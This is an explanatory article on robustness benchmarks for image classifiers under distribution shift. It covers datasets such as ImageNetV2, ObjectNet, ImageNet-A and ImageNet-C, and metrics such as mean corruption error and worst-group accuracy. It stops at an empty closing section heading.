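# Robustness benchmarks with many shifted datasets: measuring accuracy, uncertainty and stability

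## What does a robustness benchmark with many datasets measure?

A robustness benchmark is a standard test of how well a machine-learning model works on data unlike its training data. The larger benchmarks run one trained model on many test sets without retraining it. A test set may contain photographs from a different source, the original test pictures with added noise or blur, or neighbouring frames of a video. Each set yields several measurements, usually starting with accuracy, the share of right answers. Others show whether the model's probabilities are reliable, or whether its answer stays the same when the input changes in a way that should not matter.

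Most of this work concerns image classification, in which a model assigns each photograph to one class from a fixed list. The usual list comes from ImageNet, a collection with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Developers usually test a model on photographs collected in the same way as the training photographs but kept out of training. A good score on this in-distribution (ID) test set is evidence that the model will do well on other photographs collected that way. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set contains images from a different source, or altered images from the same source, but its labels still belong to classes on the model's list.

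Robustness benchmarks use many out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets because the effect of one change to an image may not predict the effect of another. In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) saw no established law for making such predictions, and no consensus even on what counts as a "natural" change.

### What a classifier puts out

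A single model can earn quite different scores on a single test set, and the reason lies in what it computes. For every class on its list the classifier produces a number, the logit, which may be large or small, positive or negative. A formula named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(class i) = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i, K is the number of classes, and exp(z) is the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. For example, a model with three classes might output logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The model predicts cat, the class with the highest probability. Its confidence is the probability of the class it predicts, which here is 0.66.

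Doubling every logit leaves the label as cat but raises the confidence from 0.66 to 0.86. It doesn't change the order of the classes for any photograph, so accuracy over the whole test set stays the same. Two models can therefore agree on every label, and so have the same accuracy, while their average confidence differs a good deal. At most one of them can then have an average confidence equal to its accuracy, and we cannot tell which from accuracy alone.

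### How data can shift

Each example has an input X, such as a photograph, and a correct label Y. The training data follow a joint distribution P(X, Y), which describes how often each combination of input and label occurs. A distribution shift occurs when the test data follow a different joint distribution. Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution changes.

- **Covariate shift** changes the inputs, P(X), while the correct label for any given input, P(Y|X), stays the same. A plant-recognition app learns from summer photographs and meets the same trees in winter; a bare oak is still an oak.
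- **Label shift** changes how common each label is, P(Y), while the members of each class look as they did before, so that P(X|Y) holds. Influenza is rarer in July than in January, but its symptoms are the same in both months.
- **Concept shift** changes the link between input and label, P(Y|X). A monthly rent that everybody called expensive twenty years ago may count as cheap today, although the flat and the figure are identical.

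Label shift is easy to underrate because it changes only how common each class is. Suppose that 80% of influenza patients and 10% of other patients have a certain symptom. If 5% of a clinic's summer patients have influenza, a patient with the symptom has influenza with probability 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. If the winter share is 40%, that probability rises to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.06), or about 84%. A model trained on summer patients will therefore give influenza probabilities that are far too low in winter.

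Djolonga and colleagues point out that most robustness datasets for ImageNet models are covariate shifts. The images come from a new source or have been altered, but the labels keep their meaning. They identify two datasets that fit this description less well. ObjectNet shows objects in unusual poses and cluttered scenes, where it can be hard to tell which object the label should name. ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs that models from one common family, ResNet, had misclassified, so its contents depend on those models' errors as well as on the source of the images. A high score across these datasets is therefore mainly evidence about how a model handles changed inputs. It is much weaker evidence about a changed mix of classes, and it provides hardly any evidence about changes in what the labels mean.

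### Datasets on one side, metrics on the other

A benchmark of this kind gives each model a grid of scores, with a row for each dataset and a column for each metric. In Google Research's *Robustness Metrics*, a software library that Josip Djolonga and seven co-authors released in 2020, users request each score by naming the metric and the dataset. For example, `accuracy@imagenet` is accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test photographs. `nll@imagenet_v2` is the negative log-likelihood on a re-collected version of those photographs, a penalty that grows as the model gives the true class a lower probability. `ece@imagenet_a` is the expected calibration error on ImageNet-A, an average gap between confidence and accuracy.

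Google Research sorts the measurements into three families:

- **OOD generalization** covers right answers on shifted data. The library's yardstick is human: a person without special training could still classify the objects, though the viewpoint, the setting or the clutter may have changed.
- **Stability** covers whether the predicted label and the predicted probabilities hold still under natural changes to the input.
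- **Uncertainty** covers, among other things, how well the model's probabilities reflect the true ones.

Of these families, OOD generalization is mostly measured by the accuracy column in the rows for shifted datasets. Uncertainty has several other columns, which can be filled in for any row, including ordinary ImageNet. A stability score needs several versions of the same input, such as successive frames of a video, so its cells stay empty for datasets of unrelated photographs.

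Stability also has two parts, since a model's predicted label can stay the same while its probabilities change. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (October 2026) scores the two separately for models that produce text, because a small change to the prompt can substantially alter the output probabilities even when the final answer is the same.

To use the library, the user writes a short file with a function that takes a batch of images and returns predictions. An optional second function prepares the images. Without it, the library crops each image to its central 224 by 224 pixels and rescales the pixel values to between −1 and +1. A single command then computes either the cells the user chooses or a ready-made report containing many cells.

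Robustness benchmarks can be large. Djolonga and colleagues compared 39 models on 23 robustness metrics. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) used 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions, which would make 43,452 combinations if every model were tested under every condition.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (April 2026) surveys work on methods for estimating how uncertain a language model's answers are. No two works in the survey tested on the same combination of OOD datasets, and 54% of the papers tried only one type of shift. Without a fixed set of datasets, a reader cannot tell which of two methods is more robust, even if each has a sound claim to robustness.

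An invented example shows why the columns matter as much as the rows. Two models classify the same 100 shifted photographs. Each photograph is a video frame, and the models also classify the next frame, in which the object has not changed.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Average confidence | 95% | 72% |
| Frame pairs in which the label changes | 12 | 5 |

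Model A leads on OOD generalization, classifying ten more photographs correctly than Model B, but it trails on uncertainty and stability. Its confidence is 15 points above its accuracy, compared with 2 points for Model B. A photo-search service that shows whatever the model returns would probably prefer A. A firm that uses the models' probabilities to plan its manual checks would expect 5 errors from A and find 20, while it would expect 28 from B and find 30. Anyone who averages the three rows into one score must decide how many correct answers a stable label is worth, which can't be determined from the data.

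### Beyond images, and the state of the library

According to Google Research, Robustness Metrics can evaluate any model that maps an input to logits, although all the datasets that come with the library are image datasets. A sister project, Uncertainty Baselines, partly fills this gap. Nado and Tran (2021) presented it in *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* as a collection of 83 carefully tuned reference models that covers 19 methods and nine datasets, with at least five metrics for each task. Its tasks include classifying queries to a dialogue system and estimating whether a Wikipedia comment is toxic, and some of its data are tables. Users can pass the models' outputs to Robustness Metrics for analysis.

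Researchers measure much the same things in language models. The metrics table in the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) separately lists accuracy on out-of-distribution data, the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance, consistency across rewordings of the prompt, and calibration error under shift.

Google's *Robustness Metrics* library looks dormant, though the evidence is incomplete. Its setup file, in a version with a 2024 copyright line, still carried the version number 0.0.1 and a "beta" label. The newest pending code change on Google Research's project page dated from 18 May 2022 and came from a bot. The list of pending changes omits those already merged, so this does not prove that work had stopped. There is no confirmation that the library is either maintained or formally retired in 2026. Uncertainty Baselines stayed active longer. The *uncertainty-baselines*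 entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, records new code as late as 29 April 2025. Running Robustness Metrics today will probably require some repair work, since its TensorFlow option installs that framework's nightly builds, which keep changing. A programmer can reimplement the metrics themselves in an afternoon, because they are formulas.

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* also lists the library's stability family as a metric, though the OECD states that it neither vets nor endorses the entries.

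### No adaptation to the test data

In a robustness benchmark, nobody may adapt the model with data from the test environment. Djolonga and colleagues use this rule to separate robustness from transfer learning, in which a model trains on examples of a new task before the test. They gave each model 1,000 labelled examples per task in their transfer experiments and none in their robustness experiments. Without the rule, a good score could mean either that the model coped with unfamiliar data or that it learned quickly from a sample of them, and whoever deploys the model would need to make different decisions in each case.

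The rule does not restrict earlier training, so the 39 models include some trained only on ImageNet and others trained on far larger collections before their developers tuned them to ImageNet's classes.

Choosing settings by their test scores can inflate results on a robustness benchmark. Djolonga and colleagues ran their models at eight image resolutions, from 64 to 768 pixels, and used the test scores to find the best resolution for each model. On ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, this raised accuracy significantly for most models without changing what they had learned. The researchers present these figures only as an illustration of what is possible, because developers in practice have no out-of-distribution validation set for choosing a resolution in advance. A benchmark that accepted such choices would partly measure how hard each team had searched for a good setting.

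Some researchers want to know how a model performs after adapting to the new data, for example by recomputing some of its internal averages on the unlabelled test images. The robusta package, listed on Ecosyste.ms as *The robusta toolbox for Robustness and Adaptation*, supports this kind of evaluation. Its developers recommend reporting results after adaptation because different users care about different settings. This is reasonable as long as results with and without adaptation are kept in separate tables.

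### Two neighbouring tests

The term "robustness" also covers adversarial testing, in which an attacker searches for the small change to an input that does the most damage. The resulting score describes the worst case. Djolonga and colleagues and the benchmarks they use instead measure average performance under changes that weren't designed to make the model fail. Adversarial tests have their own standardized benchmark, listed in Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench* entry.

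OOD detection is a different task, in which the model should flag inputs that belong to none of its classes, such as a photograph of a pizza given to the cat, dog and fox classifier. A model that is good at recognising foxes in fog can still label the pizza a fox with high confidence.

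## Which datasets are in the standard collections, and what does each test?

Researchers test the robustness of image classifiers mainly on seven test sets from the ImageNet family. Each uses some or all of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Five are natural shifts, which contain real images that were not modified for the test. The other two, ImageNet-C and SI-Score, are synthetic shifts, made by altering or combining existing images. The family also includes ImageNet-P and sets of video frames, which researchers use to measure stability.

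| Test set | How its makers obtained the images | Images | ImageNet classes | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | Repeated ImageNet's own collection process | 10,000 | 1,000 | Very little by design; in practice the photographs are harder |
| ObjectNet | Paid people to photograph household objects | 18,574 (of 50,000) | 113 (of 313) | Background, rotation, viewpoint and clutter, all at once |
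| ImageNet-R | Gathered paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 30,000 | 200 | Medium and style, in many mixtures |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Searched the web for sketches | about 50,000 | 1,000 | Mostly the loss of colour and texture |
| ImageNet-A | Kept photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 7,500 | 200 | The image source, plus whatever that model found hard |
| ImageNet-C | Applied 15 corruptions at 5 strengths to ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs | 3,750,000 | 1,000 | One corruption at a time |
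| SI-Score | Pasted cut-out objects onto new backgrounds | 611,608 | 62 | Size, position or rotation of the object |

These sets date from 2018 to 2020, but most remain in regular use. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R as its natural shifts, along with ImageNet-C. CLIP is a model that learned from images paired with text and classifies a picture by matching it to class names. Without adaptation, one version of CLIP correctly classified 66.7% of the ordinary ImageNet photographs and 74.0% of the ImageNet-R images.

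CLIP's scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet don't show that paintings are easier for it than photographs, because ImageNet-R has 200 classes and ImageNet has 1,000. Fewer classes mean fewer wrong answers to choose from, so a random guess is right 0.5% of the time on ImageNet-R and 0.1% on ImageNet. Taori and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing each shifted set with only the ImageNet test photographs from the same classes.

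### New photographs of the same classes

ImageNetV2 was built to check whether researchers, after almost ten years of comparing models on the same ImageNet test photographs, had been picking designs that happened to suit those photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original collection as closely as they could. They took candidates from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet's makers had used, and chose photographs uploaded in a similar period. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw grids of 48 photographs and selected those that showed a named class. The share of workers who select a photograph is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how easily people recognise it as that class.

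Recht and colleagues built the main version of the test set, MatchedFrequency, by first estimating how selection frequencies vary among ImageNet's own photographs of each class. They then drew ten new photographs per class to match. For example, if 40% of ImageNet's goldfish photographs had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish photographs would come from that range. They drew two other versions from the same pool of candidates.

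| Version | Rule for choosing photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Match ImageNet's frequencies in each class | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | Take photographs with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | Take the ten with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers removed mislabelled photographs from all three versions by hand, yet the rule for choosing photographs still changes accuracy by almost 14 points. Accuracy varies by about the same amount among all the convolutional networks they tested, excluding AlexNet, a 2012 model, and a few networks about as accurate as it. A score on "ImageNetV2" therefore means little unless the version is named, although most studies, including Djolonga and colleagues', use MatchedFrequency.

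The drop on MatchedFrequency was puzzling because its photographs had a slightly higher average selection frequency than ImageNet's (0.73 against 0.71), which should have made them a little easier. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributed most of the drop to noise in the frequencies. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of how many people would select a photograph. ImageNet's photographs had already been through one round of selection, whereas the new candidates came straight from a search and included many poor examples of their class. If a candidate and an ImageNet photograph each received nine votes out of ten, luck had probably raised the candidate's count more.

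Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in 1,024. These fair coins now have the same record as the rigged ones, but they will land heads only half the time on future flips.

More votes reduce the problem but never remove it. In a simplified model by Engstrom and colleagues, with n votes per photograph, a share n / (n + α + β) of the matched set has ImageNet's selection frequencies, where α and β describe how frequencies vary among the candidates. The rest has the selection frequencies of the unfiltered candidates. With α = β = 2, this remainder is 4/14 of the set (29%) for ten votes and 4/44 (9%) for forty.

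Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, reversing the original order. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. Two other correction methods left more unexplained, with 5.7 points for a simple reweighting of the photographs by the new votes and 4.6 for the jackknife, a standard statistical correction.

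There is better evidence that the bias exists than for how large it is. When Engstrom and colleagues used five of the original votes per photograph instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as their explanation predicts. The labels in ImageNetV2 are correct, but models do worse on it largely because its photographs are harder to recognise. The 12-point drop is therefore poor evidence that models have merely adapted to ImageNet's particular test photographs.

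In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues randomised the background, rotation and viewpoint to break the link between an object and its usual surroundings. Mechanical Turk workers took the photographs with a phone app. A model that recognises a chair partly by the dining table next to it should do badly on these images. Performance falls by 40–45% compared with other benchmarks, according to the abstract.

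Part of that fall comes from clutter in the pictures. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 photographs that share a class with ImageNet. He then ran six models on the boxes and on the whole photographs. Accuracy was around 20–30 percentage points higher on the boxes. For bananas, it rose from 26.9% to 70.3%.

Borji's code scored lower on whole photographs than Barbu and colleagues' code did, so the boxes recovered only about 10–15 points compared with their published scores. He estimated that even if the full 30 points could be added to those scores, accuracy would still be at least 15 points lower than on ImageNet. This supports Barbu and colleagues' main claim, but not the size of their headline figure.

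Borji also found some wrong labels, objects half hidden by the hand holding them, and classes that people would struggle to tell apart, such as bath towel and full-sized towel. He gives examples but no count, so we can't tell from his analysis how many points of accuracy models lose to these faults. Barbu and colleagues put human accuracy at about 95% in a pilot study, but the participants named the objects present in a scene, which is easier than guessing the one object the label refers to.

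ObjectNet also has a narrow range of subjects, because workers could photograph only things they had at home and could safely move. This rules out most of ImageNet's animals and vehicles. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), ObjectNet's licence forbids using it to tune a model's parameters and requires anyone who posts one of its images on the web to keep a one-pixel red border around it. The border presumably makes stray copies easy to recognise.

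### Paintings, sculptures and sketches

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch test whether a model still recognises an object that an artist has drawn, painted or carved. Such images are rare in ImageNet by design. Recht and colleagues note that its workers were instructed to avoid drawings and paintings.

ImageNet-Sketch consists of sketches, which keep an object's outline but drop most of its colour and texture. A model that relies on texture will be less accurate on them, and earlier research had found that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely on texture much more than people do. The dataset applies this change fairly uniformly and covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so its scores can be compared directly with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. The CLIP model that Huang and colleagues tested fell from 66.7% on ImageNet to 46.1% on ImageNet-Sketch, a drop of 20.6 points, compared with 5.9 points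 on ImageNetV2.

ImageNet-R is more varied and harder to interpret. A bronze dog has a dog's shape but a metal surface, while a cartoon dog may have neither the shape nor the surface of a real dog. A model could improve on one kind of rendition and get worse on the other without changing its total score.

### Photographs that a model got wrong

ImageNet-A contains labelled photographs from Flickr, the nature-observation site iNaturalist and other sources. It includes only those that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet misclassified. ResNet-50 is a widely used 50-layer network that classifies about 76% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. Choosing test items by a model's failures is called adversarial filtering.

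The filter affects how accuracy on ImageNet-A relates to accuracy on ImageNet. Taori and colleagues plotted one against the other and found a sharp bend, or "knee", at the ResNet-50. Models weaker than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance (0.5%). Among stronger models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. On test sets not filtered this way, the initial drop in accuracy was smaller, but later models closed the gap slowly.

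A made-up example shows how filtering can produce such a pattern. A filter model classifies 1,000 candidate photographs and gets 760 right. The test set keeps only the 240 it got wrong, so the filter model scores 0%. A second model also gets 760 of the 1,000 right, made up of 700 that the filter model got right and 60 that it got wrong. The second model scores 25% on the test set, although it is no better than the filter model overall, because the test set leaves out the 60 photographs that only the filter model got right. If a third model gets the same 700 right, but also 80 of the filter model's 240 failures, its overall accuracy is two points higher than the second model's and its test-set score is more than eight points higher.

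Weaker models that are closely related to ImageNet-A's filter model, a ResNet-50, tend to fail on the same photographs as it does, and on others too. A score of 2% on ImageNet-A may therefore reflect a model's similarity to a ResNet-50 more than its behaviour in the world.

Taori and colleagues found a parallel in SWAG, an adversarially filtered language test of commonsense reasoning. When SWAG appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%. They conclude that adversarial filtering can produce tests that are hard only for a particular class of existing models. ImageNet-A is still useful for comparing models that are all well past the knee, as most current ones are. The unadapted CLIP model, for example, scored 47.9% on it. But the accuracy gap between such a model and a ResNet-50 is largely due to the filter.

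A follow-up set, ImageNet-A-plus, reduces the influence of the background because its makers found that large, unusual backgrounds caused many of the errors on the original photographs. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) mentions the set.

### One controlled change at a time

With a natural shift, it is hard to know which difference caused an error. ImageNet-C avoids this by starting from the ordinary test photographs, so that every corrupted picture has a clean twin. It has 15 corruptions in four groups:

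- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, which resemble the grain of a cheap or badly lit sensor.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost and fog, all simulated.
- **Digital changes:** brightness, contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption comes in five strengths, which makes 75 altered copies of each of the 50,000 photographs. Developers can use four further corruptions to choose settings, instead of tuning on the test itself.

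Some corruptions are much harder than others, and a plain average would give the hardest ones the most weight. The usual summary, mean corruption error, therefore compares each model with a baseline, normally AlexNet. It adds up the model's error rates over the five strengths of a corruption, divides by AlexNet's total for the same corruption, and averages the 15 ratios. If a model's error rates on fog add up to 2.0 and AlexNet's to 4.0, the ratio for fog is 0.5. An average above 1 means the model does worse than AlexNet.

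The original 15 corruptions are a small sample of what can happen to a photograph, and Wang and colleagues describe three attempts to widen it. ImageNet-C̄ (pronounced "C-bar") adds ten corruptions that look as different as possible from the original 15. ImageNet-3DCC uses the geometry of the scene, so that fog thickens with distance instead of covering the picture evenly. CCC combines corruptions in pairs and varies their strength gradually. Combinations matter because a photograph taken at dusk from a moving car is likely to be dark, noisy and blurred at once. LAION-C, a later set, addresses the concern that models trained on web images have already seen the older corruptions.

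None of these sets varies the object itself. Djolonga and colleagues built SI-Score for that purpose, because nobody could photograph enough objects at every size, position and angle. They cut 614 objects in 62 classes out of existing photographs and pasted each onto two of 867 nature backgrounds that had no prominent object of their own. The result has three parts:

- **Size:** 92,884 images with the object upright in the centre, covering from 1% to 100% of the picture in steps of one point.
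- **Position:** 479,184 images with the object upright and covering 20% of the picture, its centre on one of 441 grid points.
- **Rotation:** 39,540 images with the object in the centre, at 18 angles and four sizes.

Djolonga and colleagues used this set to map how a model's accuracy depends on where the object is in the picture. They calculated accuracy at every grid point, divided it by the accuracy at the model's best positions, and repeated this for models trained on increasing amounts of data. With more data, accuracy improved more at the edges of the picture than in the middle, particularly in the larger of the two networks they tested. Accuracy also became more even across object angles and sizes, with the clearest gains for objects that covered 10–20% of the picture. In a comparison of two ResNet-50s that differed only in how they rescale their internal signals, the one with group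 normalization did better on small objects and the one with batch normalization did better on large ones. This difference would not be visible in a single overall score.

SI-Score's absolute scores mean less than the differences between positions, sizes or angles, because a cut-out object on a meadow has no proper shadow and often doesn't belong there. The position images make up 78% of the total, so a score pooled across all three parts mostly measures position. Djolonga and colleagues also dropped size and rotation images that showed less than 95% of the object. This left 39,540 of the 88,416 possible rotation images (614 objects, two backgrounds, 72 combinations of size and angle), so the mix of objects may differ somewhat from one angle to another.

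### Collections that supply their own training data

Some collections include their own tasks, each with training data and shifted test data, because photographs of everyday objects are a poor test of a specialised model such as a tumour classifier. Every model compared on these collections must be trained on the data provided, so the results reflect the training methods as much as the finished models.

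WILDS, which researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere released in 2021, contains ten datasets from real applications. One tests how well a model detects tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training slides. Another tests how well it identifies animals in pictures from camera traps (automatic cameras in the wild) at locations not included in the training data. The text datasets include product reviews by new reviewers and online comments that mention different demographic groups.

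The satellite dataset in WILDS, FMoW, tests whether a model can identify how a building or a piece of land is used. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) points out that the mix of classes differs between African and other regions, and that the test images were also taken several years after the training images. Real deployments combine changes in the same way, so the dataset is realistic, but a low score is hard to explain. WILDS judges models on this dataset by their accuracy in the worst region. Suppose a model gets 60% right in four regions and 30% in a fifth that supplies a tenth of the images. Its average accuracy is 57%, which hides the weak region, while its worst-region accuracy is 30%.

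DomainBed, from 2020, packages seven older datasets for domain generalization, in which a model trains on several kinds of data and is tested on a new kind. One of the seven, PACS, contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes; a model typically trains on three of these and is tested on the fourth. DomainBed became known chiefly for a negative result. Taori and colleagues report that, after careful tuning, ordinary training, which minimises the average error on all the training data, matched or beat the eight specialised methods in the comparison. The DomainBed paper questions whether some of the tasks can be solved at all, since a set of photographs, for example, doesn't show which features a cartoonist will keep.

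Tables of numbers and categories need their own collection because image corruptions such as blur don't apply to them. Three researchers at the University of Washington released TableShift in 2023, with 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from areas such as finance, health care, education and public policy. One task is to predict whether a person's income exceeds a threshold, and it tests the model on a US region that was absent from training. The researchers found that the loss of accuracy was closely related to label shift, which here means a change in how common each answer was.

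### HELM's grid for language models

For language models, the best-known grid of this kind is HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models released in 2022. Its rows are scenarios, such as answering questions, summarising news articles or detecting toxic comments. Its columns are seven metrics: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The original version had 16 core scenarios, and so 112 cells, 98 of which were filled. The other 14 are empty because some metrics make no sense for some tasks.

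HELM treats robustness as a metric measured within each scenario, whereas the ImageNet family treats each corrupted or redrawn test set as a separate dataset. To measure it, evaluators make small edits to the scenario's questions, such as adding typing errors or changing capital letters. A model's score on a question is its lowest score across all versions, so a model that answers the original correctly but fails after one typing error scores zero for that question.

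HELM's edits don't change the topic, source or difficulty of the questions. A high robustness score therefore shows that a model copes with untidy typing, but not how it would handle questions from an unfamiliar field. HELM can't easily test that because a language model's training text covers so much of the web that there is no agreed in-distribution test set from which to measure a drop in performance.

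### Shifts that the collections mostly miss

Most of the ImageNet sets are covariate shifts, so label shift goes largely untested. ImageNetV2, for example, has exactly ten photographs of every class, which no real stream of pictures would have. Label shift is easy to add, because it requires only a different selection from existing images. Huang and colleagues similarly reorder the test images so that images close together in time are related, and they can combine this with any of their other shifts. Concept shift is harder to test, because someone has to relabel the data.

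Another gap is change over time. Recht and colleagues used only old Flickr photographs because things such as cars and mobile phones had changed since ImageNet's makers collected theirs. That was right for their purpose, but it means that ImageNetV2 doesn't test how a model copes with newer objects.

Reversed correlations have also had little coverage. Many classifiers learn to use the background as a clue, and most test sets make that clue less reliable but not misleading. Lynch and colleagues built Spawrious to make it misleading. They used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to generate 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of place, and a captioning model to discard pictures with no visible dog. In the hardest one-to-one version, 97% of the bulldogs in one part of the training data are in the jungle and 97% of the dachshunds are in the mountains, but every bulldog in the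 test data is in the mountains.

An ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 with ordinary fine-tuning on this version got 65.7% right. Its accuracy fell to 47.0% on another version, in which pairs of breeds swap pairs of places between training and test (random guessing gives 25%). The best specialised method reached 58.3%. Unlike on DomainBed, the choice of method clearly mattered. The pictures come from an image generator, so it is uncertain how far these results carry over to photographs of real dogs.

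The most serious omission may be shifts between demographic groups and between regions of the world. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that their 213 test conditions include no shift between demographic groups, and that ImageNet represents the world's regions unevenly. They mention Inclusive Images, which has a better balance of pictures from Africa, Asia and South America, but they had not yet added it to their tests. WILDS tests some of these shifts with its satellite images and online comments. But a photo classifier can do well on all seven ImageNet sets without being tested on whether it recognises a kitchen in Lagos as reliably as one in Boston.

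## When does a higher score on shifted data mean a more robust model?

A model can classify more shifted photographs correctly than another model and still lose far more of its accuracy when the data change. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two models, called A and B here. The table also includes an invented Model C, which does badly on both the original and the shifted data.

| | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Drop | Ratio |
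|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 0.94 |
| Model B | 90% | 76% | 14 points | 0.84 |
| Model C | 40% | 39% | 1 point | 0.98 |

Shifted accuracy ranks B first. The drop (ordinary accuracy minus shifted accuracy) and the ratio of shifted to ordinary accuracy both rank B last and C first, although nobody would want to use C. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would rank above C on both measures. It would be right about 0.1% of the time on both test sets, so its drop would be zero and its ratio 1. *Leaving Reality to Imagination* (2023) calls the drop the accuracy gap and warns that a classifier may close it while becoming less accurate.

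The drop and the ratio can also rank two models in opposite orders. A model that falls from 50% to 45% accuracy loses fewer points than one that falls from 90% to 84%, but it keeps 90% of its original accuracy while the other keeps 93%.

Both measures need an ordinary test set with the same classes as the shifted one, because some classes are harder than others. Suppose a model gets 76% of all ImageNet test photographs right, 68% of those in the 113 classes shared with ObjectNet, and 50% of the ObjectNet photographs. The drop is 26 points from the full ImageNet test set but 18 from the shared classes. The eight-point difference comes from the choice of classes, not the shift.

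### Worst-group accuracy

The worst-region score that WILDS uses for its satellite images is an example of worst-group accuracy, which is a model's lowest accuracy on any group of images. By this measure, a model that scores 70%, 70% and 65% in three regions ranks above one that scores 90%, 90% and 60%, even though the second is much more accurate on average. This ranking is sensible only for someone who has to serve every region.

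Small groups make this measure unreliable. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of ten groups, and the test has 50 images per group. Some groups will score above 80% and others below by chance, and the lowest score will average about 71%. The model will appear to have a weak group even though it has none. With 1,000 images per group, the lowest score would average about 78%.

Some training methods, a form of distributionally robust optimisation, optimise this measure directly by minimising the error in the worst group instead of the average error. Taori and colleagues knew of no finished ImageNet model of this kind, so their results do not cover the approach.

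### Mean corruption error

Mean corruption error (mCE), the usual summary for ImageNet-C, averages the ratios of a model's error rates to AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the measure in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* and wrote that "any baseline will do", even one that is wrong every time. Dividing by that baseline's 100% error rate changes nothing, so the result is the plain average error. The choice of baseline can change which model scores best, even though any baseline puts the corruptions on a common scale.

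| | Error on noise | Error on fog | Plain average | Average ratio to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90% | 60% | 75% | 1.00 |
| Model P | 54% | 51% | 52.5% | 0.725 |
| Model Q | 72% | 36% | 54% | 0.70 |

P makes fewer errors in total, but Q has the better mCE. mCE gives more weight to a point of error on fog because AlexNet makes fewer errors on fog, not because of anything about fog in the real world.

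Papers may also differ in how they produce the numbers. Wang and colleagues' formula allows any baseline model, so a reader has to check which one a paper used. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that slightly different versions of the ImageNet-C procedure are in use, and reports the plain average error next to mCE. JPEG compression is one known cause of differences. The published ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed, so a noisy photograph from that set also has some compression damage. Researchers who add the noise in memory avoid this damage.

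Since mCE includes the errors a model makes on clean photographs, a model can improve its score simply by becoming more accurate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore proposed a second score, relative mCE, based on how much the error rises:

relative error on a corruption = (model's corrupted error − model's clean error) / (AlexNet's corrupted error − AlexNet's clean error)

Suppose AlexNet's error rises from 44% to 75% in fog and a newer model's rises from 24% to 58%. The ordinary ratio divides the newer model's error in fog by AlexNet's, giving 58/75, or 0.77, which looks like clear progress. The relative ratio divides the increases in error instead, giving 34/31, or 1.10, so by this measure the newer model is slightly worse. In the real results, ResNet-50 similarly had an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105.0, both as percentages of AlexNet's score. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that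 corruption robustness in itself had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet.

That conclusion may be a little harsh. AlexNet misclassified about 44% of clean photographs, so its accuracy could fall by at most another 56 points, while ResNet-50 misclassified 24% and could fall by 76. Relative mCE is based on the drop in accuracy, so it tends to favour models with low accuracy on clean images.

Differences in clean accuracy do not explain every difference in corruption scores, though. DenseNet-121, a network in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones, made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean photographs (25.6% against 23.9%) but had the better mCE (73.4) and relative mCE (92.8). When a model scores better on both measures despite lower clean accuracy, we can be fairly confident that it handles these corruptions better.

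### Effective robustness

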